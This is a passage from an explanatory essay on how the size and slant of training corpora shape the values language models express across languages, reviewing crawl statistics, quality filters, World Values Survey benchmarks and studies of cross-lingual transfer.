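# Amount of text or slant of text: how training corpora limit the range of values in language models

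## What would make a training corpus representative, and why does it matter for value pluralism?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a unit that usually corresponds to a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, which contains trillions of words of text, mostly from the web. Developers then turn the pretrained model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude through post-training, which trains it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers.

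People ask AI assistants about marriage, religion, politics and raising children, subjects on which people disagree both between societies and within them. Value pluralism here means a model's capacity to represent those differing values. A corpus can limit that capacity because it has very little text in some languages, or because the text in a language, however much there is, comes from a narrow set of writers or institutions. Critics call the corpus unrepresentative in either case, but the word covers several different complaints, and a corpus can address one and still fail badly on another.

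### How a model takes opinions from text

In pretraining, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that the author really wrote, and adjusts the model so that this token becomes a little more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. Suppose that after some opening *c* the corpus continues with *y* in a fraction *q(y | c)* of cases, while the model assigns *y* the probability *p(y | c)*. The average penalty is then

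−Σ *q(y | c)* log *p(y | c)*,

and it is smallest when *p* equals *q*. So if 80 of every 100 passages about where newlyweds should live recommend a home of their own, and 20 recommend living with the husband's parents, training pushes the model towards the same 80–20 split. Nobody has to instruct it in either opinion. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, draw the practical inference that more text from a population ought to give a model a better representation of that population.

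However, these frequencies reflect the amount of text rather than the number of people, so a blogger with a thousand posts on family life outweighs hundreds of neighbours who never post. The prediction also depends on the earlier text in the passage, including its language, style and apparent author, so a pretrained model's answers about newlyweds vary with the context. Some of what it learned from English text will also affect its answers in Khmer, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. Post-training may then narrow the range of answers.

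### How developers build a corpus

Most large corpora start from a web crawl. A crawler is a program that downloads pages from a list of known addresses, then follows their links to others. The main public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains, crawled in two weeks.

Raw web pages make poor training data until they are refined. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) describe how they refined them into an open corpus in almost 200 languages. They began with about 7.2 petabytes of archives from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. They stripped menus and page code from the text, used a classifier to guess each document's language, and deleted near-copies. They then scored each document on features such as its length and odd characters, so that users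 could keep only the better-rated ones. About 30 trillion tokens remained.

Each step introduces errors, and some affect whose text ends up in which part of the corpus. Native or fluent speakers who inspected samples found that the "Bosnian" part was mostly Serbian.

### From a society to a corpus

Several rounds of selection determine whose writing ends up in a training corpus. Only some of a country's people write, and only some of their writing reaches the public web. A crawler finds part of that, a filter keeps part of what the crawler found, and the developer decides how often each language appears in training. The losses multiply. For example, if a society consists of two groups of equal size, one group might publish half as much per head as the other, have half as large a share of its pages found by the crawler, and have half as large a share of those pages kept by the filter. That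 group would then supply one token for every eight from the other, or about 11% of the corpus, despite being half of the society.

Many people are left out of training corpora before any crawler runs. About a third of the world's people do not use the internet, according to United Nations figures reproduced in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Among those who do, a small and unrepresentative minority writes the text that developers value most. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) collected the evidence for English. Wikipedia's editors are disproportionately male and urban, and a relatively small number of them write most of the content. Several corpora have used links posted by Reddit users to find good pages, and in 2016 Reddit's users were 71% male and 59% aged 18 to 29.

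People also don't always write in the language they speak at home. Tagalog is a major language of the Philippines but makes up only 0.010% of Common Crawl. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, attributes this to the dominance of English on the Philippine internet. Much of what Filipinos think may therefore reach a model in English. And where a government punishes dissent, published text can differ entirely from private opinion.

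At the crawling stage, pages that few others link to are hard to find, so Common Crawl has asked speakers of languages other than English to submit the addresses of sites they know. The resulting language shares are very uneven. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.58% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, compared with 1.35% for Turkish, 0.70% for Persian and 0.65% for Arabic. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* compares slightly earlier page shares with each language's share of the world's speakers. The last column of the table below gives the ratio of the two.

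| Language | Share of crawled pages (%) | Share of world's speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has the most pages overall, but German and Japanese have more pages per speaker. These figures need some caution because Common Crawl identifies languages with a detector that recognises only 160 of them, while *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of language resources, covers 8,168. *M-GATE* adds that the detector probably undercounts Arabic because of its dialects and script. A language with a small share of the crawl can still have a lot of text. Persian accounts for well under 1% of crawled pages, but Mortazavi and colleagues list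 a cleaned Persian corpus of 72.9 billion tokens. A low-resource language is one with little digital text relative to the leading languages, so the term fits Khmer (0.009% of the crawl) far better than Persian.

Developers ultimately decide the proportions of a training corpus, so the web alone does not determine how much of it is English. Oepen and colleagues counted tokens in four open corpora that all draw on web crawls, and found that English made up 35% of one, 38% of another, 55% of their own and 78% of Hugging Face's FineWeb.

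Developers can shift the proportions again at training time by drawing text from each language with a probability proportional to *n*^α, where *n* is the number of tokens available and α lies between 0 and 1. HPLT 3.0 has about 16 trillion English tokens and 3.2 billion Basque ones, a ratio of 5,000 to 1. With α at 0.3, the value that Meta's researchers chose for their multilingual model XLM-R, the ratio in training drops to about 13 to 1. This gives Basque more weight by repeating the same pages many times, but it doesn't add text from any new Basque writers.

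### What quality filters remove

Filtering involves a judgement about whose writing is worth keeping, though it seems like routine cleaning. The best-known measurement concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Its developers trained a simple classifier to distinguish text they considered good (Wikipedia, books, and pages linked from popular Reddit posts) from a random sample of Common Crawl, and used the classifier's scores to decide which crawled pages to keep. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from the published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers made a good test because the genre stays roughly constant while the writers' circumstances vary, and each school's postcode links it to census data.

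Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas received higher scores, but each effect was modest. In a regression over 968 schools, the average quality score was one percentage point higher for every 14-point increase in the urban share of the population, 17-point increase in the share of college-educated adults, or doubling of home values. All the variables together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food, and those in the first or second person scored about 5 points lower than other pieces. The scores did not track accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received indistinguishable ratings.

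This evidence is about authors and only indirectly about values, because Gururangan and colleagues did not classify the opinions in the articles. But they found that, before controlling for other factors, newspapers from Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher, so a filter for style can plausibly act as a weak filter for politics too.

The problem seems to have persisted after GPT-3. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched a dozen open corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. An automatic classifier found it in about 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered corpus and in 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only text with high educational value. Native speakers judged many of the classifier's matches in a sample to be false positives, so the true shares are probably lower. Most of the 16 filters the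 team tested were more likely to keep mainstream white English than African American Language.

Filters can skew a corpus in opposite directions. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to English pages from Common Crawl. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of the sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. A quality filter built around Reddit-linked text removed 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of the mentions of Western men. It is therefore hard to tell which way a corpus is skewed just from knowing that its developer filtered it, and Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers do not publish the information needed to work this out.

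### Representative of what?

Linguists faced this question long before language models, when they began assembling corpora for dictionaries and grammars. Under the definition in Douglas Biber's *Representativeness in corpus design* (1993), a sample is more representative the more of a population's variation it covers. This definition puts range ahead of proportion because a corpus strictly proportional to the language people produce would be overwhelmingly conversation, with hardly any laws, sermons or scientific articles. In Biber's method, the builder defines the population and its types of text, collects a pilot corpus, measures how much the language varies in it, revises the design, and repeats the cycle. Builders of web corpora instead collect the text first and find out afterwards what it contains.

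Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, find that other fields use "representative" to mean typical, proportionate, inclusive, or simply accurate. They trace part of the word's appeal to an ideal that the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer illustrated in 1897 with two barrels, one small and one very large, whose contents have the same composition wherever one draws from them. No sample can match the whole on every variable at once, so someone has to decide which variables count. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" is rarely enough without further specification. Sinclair (2004), in *Corpus and Text*, is more resigned, accepting that the notion is unsteady but that corpus builders cannot avoid it.

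Modern survey methods can partly correct for an unrepresentative sample. A pollster who interviews too many pensioners can weight the answers to compensate, as long as each person's chance of being selected is known. Nobody knows the corresponding chances for web pages, let alone for the people who wrote them, so this standard correction isn't available for a training corpus.

A pretraining corpus could be representative of at least three things. The first is the text that exists. Skrenta (2026), in *Q2 2026 Update*, writes for the Common Crawl Foundation that its dataset should be "representative of the open web". A crawl could meet that standard perfectly and still reproduce every inequality in who publishes. The second is the speakers of a language, or the members of a society, each counted once. By that standard, the Chinese share in the table should more than double and the German share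 should shrink. The third is the range of defensible views, which extends Biber's idea from kinds of text to kinds of opinion.

These targets conflict. In a country where 95% of adults think divorce is wrong, a corpus that mirrors the speakers' views gives the other side about 5% of the text on divorce. A corpus that covers the defensible views needs enough of that side's writing for a model to argue its case well, and no sampling procedure can determine which views are defensible.

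### Three senses of pluralism

Which target matters depends on what one wants from the model. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things that one might want.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the set of policies that a public regards as acceptable at a given time. For a question *x*, Sorensen and colleagues define the window *W(x)* as the set of all reasonable answers, meaning those supported by suggestive evidence or by a significant part of the population. A model is Overton-pluralistic if it presents all of *W(x)* instead of picking one answer. Gaps in the corpus therefore matter much more than the exact proportions among the positions it contains, because a model will omit or weakly state a reasonable position that almost nobody has written down. Drawing the window too wide, however, creates false balance.

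Steerable pluralism means that a model, on request, answers faithfully from a given viewpoint, such as that of a Confucian or a rural Nigerian. Text that describes a group without coming from it, or that shows only one side of its life, makes this harder. Deas and colleagues report that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4, a widely used web corpus, may be unfit for a model to imitate and may reinforce harmful stereotypes. Oepen and colleagues found up to 25 languages, many of them African, in which Bible websites supplied more than half of the documents. A model trained mainly on scripture in a language has little basis for answering questions about how its speakers see money or marriage.

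Distributional pluralism requires a model to give each answer as often as a given population does. If 60% of Turks agree with a statement, a model speaking for Turks should agree 60% of the time. The harmful failure is getting these proportions wrong, and every step from society to corpus can distort them. Sorensen and colleagues note a drawback of this definition, which is that the model will also express harmful opinions often if they are common.

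Steering and matching both require a reference group whose values the model should reflect faithfully. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that anyone who claims a model is pluralistic should name that group, whether it is a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. For distributional pluralism, researchers mostly use opinion polls as the reference. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpinionsQA, which covers the United States, and GlobalOpinionsQA as two widely used benchmarks of this kind.

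Much of the international survey data comes from the World Values Survey. Since 1981, national teams have put a largely common questionnaire to representative samples of adults every few years, asking, for example, whether most people can be trusted and how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. To test a model, researchers give it the same question, record the probability it assigns to each answer, and compute a distance from the human percentages. They often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a country splits 60–40 on a question and the model splits 90–10, the divergence is about 0.09. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions in this way. Averages can mislead, because a country split evenly between 1 and 10 on divorce has the same mean as one split evenly between 5 and 6.

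The World Values Survey is the best available measure for many countries, but it is imperfect. It samples people by country, whereas corpora are sorted by language, and Arabic and Spanish speakers each live in about twenty countries. Respondents choose from fixed answers and may not be candid with an interviewer. Translated questions may also lack what survey researchers call measurement invariance, which means measuring the same thing on the same scale everywhere. Finally, the survey records what people think, but that does not determine which views belong in the Overton window.

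### Quantity and composition

A corpus can misrepresent a society through the amount of text in the society's language or the mix of views in that text. The quantity effect is the change in a model's expressed values when the number of tokens in that language changes but the mix of views stays the same. The composition effect is the change when the mix of views changes but the number of tokens stays the same.

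The newlyweds can illustrate both effects. Suppose a young man in Phnom Penh asks an assistant, in Khmer, whether he and his wife should live with his parents. There are few Khmer pages on the subject, so the model relies on what it learned from English and recommends a flat of their own. If a hundred times as many Khmer pages, with the same division of opinion, would have changed the answer, the difference is a quantity effect. Now suppose a woman asks the same question in a language with billions of pages, where most pages about young couples and housing come from estate agents. She gets the same advice. More text from the same sources would not change it, but replacing half of the estate agents' pages with letters, essays and forum posts might. That difference would be a composition effect. Composition effects need not involve politics. In the larger European languages of HPLT 3.0, Oepen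 and colleagues found that text written to sell something was among the most common kinds.

When a language has little text, that text is often slanted too, because the language tends to have few publishers. Common Crawl's news archive gains millions of articles a month in English or Spanish. *Infini-News* (2026) found volumes four to six orders of magnitude lower for five low-resource languages, with only one publisher appearing in some months and none in others. In a month with one publisher, the archive's news in that language reflects only that publisher's outlook.

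When little else is published in a language, governments often still publish in it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured the share of pages from state media in FineWeb-2, a multilingual companion to FineWeb, and found 0.2% for Chinese, 1.0% for Russian, 8.3% for Turkmen and 17.8% for Uyghur. Chinese and Russian state media publish a great deal, but their share is small because those languages have so much other writing. Uyghur has far less other writing, and collecting ten times as much Uyghur text from the same mix of sources would leave the state media share at 17.8%.

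## What does a shortage of text in a language do to the values a model expresses?

If the amount of text matters, a model should misjudge a society's values more often when there is little text in that society's language. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. The models were much more accurate in languages with many websites. The link between accuracy and the number of websites is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and a shortage of text may explain only part of it.

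### A test in 21 languages

The team took 94 questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey, on subjects such as the role of women, work, religion, migration and trust in institutions. They left out questions about personal circumstances, such as how happy the respondent is. They then chose 21 pairs of a country and a language, including Hausa in Nigeria, Greek in Greece and Spanish in Peru. Most of these languages belong mainly to one country, so text in the language should mostly reflect that country's values. (They dropped Mandarin, which has heavily censored online text and lacked many of the survey questions.)

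For every question, the team gave the model the wording in the local language and asked it to answer with a number on the survey's own scale, as a citizen of that country would. They averaged three runs and compared the result with the average answer of the human respondents, who numbered 29,590 in all. If *g* is the model's average and *m* the survey's, they counted an error whenever

|*g* − *m*| / *m* ≥ 0.5.

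The error rate for a country and language is the percentage of the 94 questions on which the model made such an error.

Kazemi and colleagues measured a language's resources by its share of the world's websites, which ranged from 49.7% for English to 0.0001% for Hausa and Shona. They used the logarithm of this share, which assumes that each tenfold increase in text helps about equally. Log website share explained 44% of the variance in error rates for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4-turbo. Error rates in the lowest-resource languages were more than five times those in the highest-resource ones.

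The 44% is the share of the variation among 21 error rates that a straight line based on website shares can predict. It does not measure what fraction of a model's knowledge of values comes from web text, though a common wording of the result can easily be misread that way. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), a critique of this kind of test, repeats that wording, in which 44% of GPT-4o's "ability to reflect societal values" correlates with a language's digital resources.

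Security, ethical norms and political culture accounted for most of the gap between languages. On most other subjects, error rates were similar for high- and low-resource languages. Error rates for Swahili and Hindi were also lower than their shares of websites would predict. Kazemi and colleagues suggest this is because English is so common in Kenya and India, which would mean that a model can learn about a society from text in another language.

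The figure dropped from 72% to 44% even though the website shares were the same for both models. Kazemi and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI had gone beyond scraped web text to improve GPT-4o in other languages. The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages narrowed by about 10 percentage points in the move to GPT-4o, partly because the error rate for English in the United States went up.

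### An error rule that depends on the scale

Dividing by the survey average makes the rule much stricter when that average is small. Most of the survey's questions on ethical norms ask how justifiable something is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Suppose the average answer on divorce is 2 in country A and 8 in country B, and a model answers 3 for A and 5 for B. The model is one point off for A and three points off for B, but only its answer for A counts as an error. If the survey had numbered the same answers in the opposite direction, so that 10 meant "never", only the model's answer for B would count as an error.

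| Case | Survey average | Model's answer | Gap in points | Gap relative to average | Counts as an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% | Yes |
| Country B | 8 | 5 | 3 | 37.5% | No |
| Country A, scale reversed | 9 | 8 | 1 | 11% | No |
| Country B, scale reversed | 3 | 6 | 3 | 100% | Yes |

Reversing the scale swaps the two verdicts, even though the people's opinions and the model's stay the same. The rule also misses some mistakes, because on a scale that ends at 10, a model can't overestimate an average above about 6.7 by enough to count as an error.

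This could bias the main result. Averages on the justifiability questions tend to be low in socially conservative countries, and several low-resource languages in the sample come from such countries, including Nigeria and Ethiopia. The rule would then produce extra errors for those languages on one of the three subjects where the gap appeared. On other questions the bias could go in the opposite direction, so its net effect is unclear without a reanalysis.

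The team knew that the 50% threshold was arbitrary, so they tried others. The link with website share was strongest at around 60% and weaker at low thresholds, and at 10% nearly every language had a high error rate. So the models were somewhat wrong about nearly every society, and badly wrong more often where the language had few websites. But every threshold they plotted involves the same division by the average. An earlier version of the analysis converted all scales to 1–10 and counted gaps of three points. The team abandoned that method because the error rate depended on the type of scale, but the new rule has the same problem.

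### Twenty-one data points

The study used 94 questions and almost 30,000 respondents, but website share varies only between languages, so the regression has 21 data points. Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 72% for the GPT-4o figure and 43% to 88% for GPT-4-turbo. The link is unlikely to be pure chance, but the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish 44% from 30%.

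Other research across languages has the same difficulty. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which tests whether the reasoning that a model writes out really drives its answers, covers eight languages and counts each as one data point, however many answers the models gave. Its significance test compares the observed trend with the trends from all 40,320 ways of assigning the resource levels to the languages. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compares the political position that models treat as neutral in each of 16 languages with World Values Survey data. It finds no significant correlation on any of 11 topics, but describes the test as underpowered. With 16 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant at the usual 5% level, even before correcting for the number of topics tested.

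Kazemi and colleagues' 21 points also fall into two groups. Thirteen languages each have at least 0.2% of websites and eight have 0.04% or less, so the fitted line is largely a comparison between two groups of countries. The lower group is India, Myanmar, Kenya, the Philippines, Tajikistan, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, none of which is rich. The higher group includes the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for GDP per capita or for cultural similarity to wealthy countries.

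The regression of error rate on website share leaves a serious gap, because it doesn't show whether a shortage of text causes the errors. A model that gave American answers for every country would make fewer errors for Germany than for Nigeria, because German values are closer to American ones. Its error rate would therefore fall as website share rose, and the regression could look much like the real one. Yet adding Hausa text to this model's corpus might not change its answers.

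Larger samples of countries haven't solved the problem, because richer countries also tend to have more internet access. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to estimate people's guesses, in 125 countries, about how many of their compatriots would give part of their income to fight climate change. GDP per capita explained 11% to 27% of the variation in the models' errors, and internet access explained 8% to 24%. The study measures beliefs about other people rather than values, but its results show how hard it would be to separate the two causes by comparing countries alone. The link is also weaker than in Kazemi and colleagues' much smaller sample.

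### Other surveys and newer models

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to a replication, though it uses a different questionnaire. The researchers had ten American and Chinese models answer a 24-question survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. The survey, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism. To avoid rewarding a model just because a country is close to the world average, the researchers divided each country's distance from that average by the model's error. A higher ratio is better.

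This ratio correlated very strongly with the share of web content in a country's main language, and also with its GDP. But the United States scored 1.99, compared with 1.13 for Germany in second place, and also has by far the largest share of web content. One outlier like that can produce a strong correlation almost by itself. The rest of the ranking fits the theory less well. India came fourth and the Philippines sixth, ahead of Russia (twelfth) and Portugal (nineteenth), although Hindi and Filipino have a tiny fraction of the websites that Russian and Portuguese have.

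In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models from 2023 and 2024 on 160 World Values Survey questions for 59 countries. They compared whole distributions of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which avoids the division problem. Accuracy was higher for Australia, North America and Europe than for Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, it rose with GDP per capita, internet use and quality of government. In this part of the study they asked every question in English, so the results measure what a model can report about a country, which may differ from how it answers in that country's language.

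*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) covers the most recent models. It compares GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and several older models with the survey's results for 66 countries, where a score of 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. It matched Mongolia and Slovakia surprisingly well, but did not match China especially well, even though a Chinese company developed it and it is fluent in Chinese. Liu and colleagues conclude that the size of a corpus is not enough to predict how well a model will match a country.

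None of these three studies repeats Kazemi and colleagues' regression, and GPT-5, the newest model in any of them, dates from August 2025. Models newer than GPT-4o are clearly still more accurate for some countries than for others. It is unclear whether log website share would still explain anything like 44% of that variation in 2026 models, especially since the figure had already dropped so far between two successive OpenAI models.

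### Speaking a language and knowing its speakers

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether the problem disappears as models become better at more languages. They used three of Google's Gemma models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o) in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

Rystrøm and colleagues asked each model, in Danish for instance, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down the responses, without naming a country in the prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo then labelled each imagined response as for or against, which gave a percentage in favour for every topic. They correlated these percentages with the real ones from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They then estimated how this correlation changed with a model's score on language benchmarks, separately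 for each language and each family of models.

For Gemma, better language skills were associated with a closer match to local values in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the relationship was positive and statistically significant only in English (a coefficient of 0.11, *p* = 0.04). It was not significant in Portuguese (0.089, *p* = 0.10) or Danish (0.009, *p* = 0.89), and was significantly negative in Dutch (−0.19, *p* = 0.004). The highest correlations with human opinion were only about 0.4.

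Self-consistency was a stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62. It measures how similar a model's answers are when different prompts raise the same topic. When Rystrøm and colleagues resampled the human survey data, consistency ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The models were less consistent, particularly outside English. Some of what looks like missing information about local values is therefore noise in the answers, and the results of Kazemi and colleagues, who averaged only three runs, will include some of this noise too.

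These results undermine the assumption that a model that has learned a language well has also learned its speakers' opinions. They don't refute the link between scarcity and error, because Rystrøm and colleagues compared different models in the same language, while Kazemi and colleagues compared different languages in the same model. All four languages are also well resourced, and each family contributes only three models. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of cultural facts in many languages, also suggests that fluency doesn't guarantee cultural knowledge. Almost half of the models' wrong answers (47.3%) misidentified a cultural practice, belief or symbol, often in fluent prose.

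Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether each model's answers were closer to American values than to local ones. Five of the six models leaned towards American values in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese. Dutch has more web text than Danish, so the amount of text does not predict this order. Post-training on English examples and preferences could also produce an American lean in other languages.

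### Why scarcity pulls answers in one direction

When a model has little training text in a language, the opinions it expresses in that language are more likely to resemble those in English text than to be erratic, too conservative on one question and too liberal on the next. The reason is cross-lingual transfer. The same parameters process all languages, so a small amount of Khmer text may be enough to teach the model which Khmer words correspond to concepts it already has from English. Learning where Khmer speakers' opinions differ from those in English text takes much more Khmer text.

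A simple formula from statistics illustrates the difference. Let *s* be the share of passages in the local language that favour some view, and *d* the share in the dominant language. Let *n* be the number of relevant local passages, and let *k* express how heavily the model relies on the dominant language, measured in equivalent local passages. The model's estimate of local opinion is then a weighted average:

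*estimate* = (*n* × *s* + *k* × *d*) / (*n* + *k*).

Suppose that 80% of Khmer passages about newlyweds recommend living with the husband's parents, that 10% of English ones do, and that *k* is 1,000. With 100 relevant Khmer passages, the model would recommend this about 16% of the time. With 1,000 passages the figure rises to 45%, and with 100,000 to 79%. A model that had learned only from the 100 Khmer passages would typically be within about 4 points of 80%, and would be too high as often as too low. With transfer, the error is much larger and always towards English.

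Rearranging the formula gives the size of the error:

*estimate* − *s* = [*k* / (*n* + *k*)] × (*d* − *s*).

The error is the product of scarcity and distance. If Khmer and English text agreed about newlyweds, the model would be right with hardly any Khmer text. Real networks do not work by counting like this, so the formula is an idealisation. But it suggests why a regression on website share alone is so hard to interpret, since the countries with the least text also tend to be far from the United States in their values. It could also explain exceptions such as Slovakia, if opinion there is close to what the model has learned from larger languages.

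Kazemi and colleagues' error rule can't show whether such a pull exists, because it discards the direction of each error. Jian and colleagues did look at direction when they compared Iraq with the United States using GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of their nine models. On more than half of the questions, the model's simulated Iraqi answers were closer to real American answers than to real Iraqi ones. The example they highlight is weaker evidence of a pull than this overall count. About 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, but the model predicted about 40% for both countries, which is well below even the American figure.

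The pull may sometimes be towards an average across countries rather than towards the United States. Sukiennik and colleagues found that their models' scores for all 20 countries clustered near the middle of nearly every dimension. Liu and colleagues similarly concluded that DeepSeek-R1 captures an average view across countries. A tendency to choose moderate answers would also produce this pattern. Testing for a pull towards English-language answers therefore requires questions on which those answers are far from the middle of the scale.

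More direct evidence about transfer comes from models' internal activations. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, studied seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, in 16 languages. They collected pairs of texts that differ on one concept, such as a request for instructions on making breakfast and a request for instructions on making a bomb. They ran both texts through a model and subtracted one text's activations at the last token from the other's. They averaged these differences over many pairs to get a direction in the model's internal space that represents the concept. To check the direction, they measured how often they could use it to tell which text was which in new pairs.

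They could then take the direction for fairness from English and use it on Swahili texts. If it did at least as well as the direction from Swahili itself, they counted the concept as transferring from English to Swahili. In Llama 2, whose pretraining corpus was about 90% English, and Qwen, which was trained mainly on Chinese and English, concepts transferred mostly from high-resource languages to low-resource ones. In BLOOMZ, whose corpus was only 30% English, transfer was more balanced and often worked in both directions, though languages with extremely little text still mostly received concepts from high-resource languages.

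This fits the idea that a model interprets languages with little training text through those with more, and that the mix of languages in the corpus influences how far it does so. But it does not show that a model will recommend American living arrangements to a Cambodian couple, because the concepts tested are very general and recognising harmfulness is different from expressing an opinion on divorce. The texts were machine translations of English datasets, so the test measures how well a model recognises an English-language idea of fairness in Swahili, and cannot detect a distinct Swahili one. The measure also tends to favour languages that a model handles well, although Xu and colleagues report that this does not fully explain the pattern. The three model families also differ in more than their language mix.

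If scarcity causes the pull, adding text should weaken it. Jian and colleagues compared a Llama 2 model with versions that had received continued pretraining on a mixture of English and one other language (Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish), followed by the same post-training. Average accuracy improved slightly for all six language groups. For Arabic the average gain was about 1.6%, but results for individual countries ranged from a loss of about 1.2% for Jordan to a gain of 3.4% for Morocco. The added text also brought its own mix of views, so even these small gains do not isolate the effect of quantity.

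### What to count as the amount of text

So far "amount" has mostly meant a language's share of websites, which is a crude measure because a site may hold one page or a million. Different counts also disagree badly. Persian has slightly more websites than Chinese in Kazemi and colleagues' table (1.3% against 1.2%), but Chinese has about eight times as many pages as Persian in Common Crawl. Because the regression uses the logarithm of each language's share, such disagreements matter even for the smallest languages. Filipino accounts for 0.0013% of websites in the table, while Common Crawl's figure for Tagalog, on which Filipino is based, is 0.010%. Using Common Crawl's figure instead would move the Philippines almost as far along the regression's horizontal axis as going from 1% to 10% of the web.

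Tokens are closer to what a model learns from, and *The Reliance Hypothesis* measures a language's resources by the logarithm of its token count. But the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into them. According to OpenAI figures that Kazemi and colleagues quote, the same Hindi passage takes 90 tokens with GPT-4-turbo's tokenizer and 31 with GPT-4o's. If each model's own tokenizer were used to count the same Hindi text, the text would appear to have shrunk by about two thirds. Comparisons therefore need one tokenizer throughout, or a count of characters or words adjusted for how compactly each language is written. They should also count only distinct text, not repeated passes over the same pages.

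The values a model expresses on a question also depend less on the total amount of text in the language than on the amount about that question, which is the *n* in the formula above. A language whose web text is mostly scripture could have millions of tokens but almost none about working mothers or trust in the police.

The most relevant count would be of documents that speakers of the language wrote themselves. A machine-translated hotel page in Hausa adds to the Hausa total and helps a model with Hausa grammar, but any opinions in it come from whoever wrote the original. If the original was in English, the page makes Hausa text more similar to English text, which strengthens the English influence that more Hausa text was supposed to weaken. Mislabelled pages also inflate totals, as in HPLT 3.0, whose "Bosnian" part is mostly Serbian. Rystrøm and colleagues, citing a 2022 audit of web-crawled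 datasets by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues, describe even the Danish and Dutch text in training corpora as low in quality, though neither is a very small language.

A count by language also leaves out what speakers of that language write in other languages. For example, Kenyans and Indians also write in English, which may explain why error rates for Swahili and Hindi were lower than predicted. A crawler records a page's address and text but usually can't determine who wrote it or whether it is a translation, so better counts will depend on speakers of each language reading samples and classifying them by hand.

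## What does slanted text do when the language and the amount of text are held fixed?

To measure a composition effect, a researcher needs at least two bodies of text in the same language, equal in size but different in outlook, and a model trained on each. An early comparison of Chinese encyclopedias kept the language constant but not the amount of text. Later experiments kept both constant, and the latest also partly matched the topics. All of them found that slanted text changes the views a model expresses, but the size of the effect in a large commercial model is much less certain.

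### Two encyclopedias in one language

China has blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015, and did so on and off before then. Mainland readers are more likely to use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the search company Baidu. The company reviews every edit before publishing it, editors must register their real names, and pages on sensitive subjects such as national leaders may cite only government outlets. Yang and Roberts (2021) report in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* that the site returned an error when they tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement, the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

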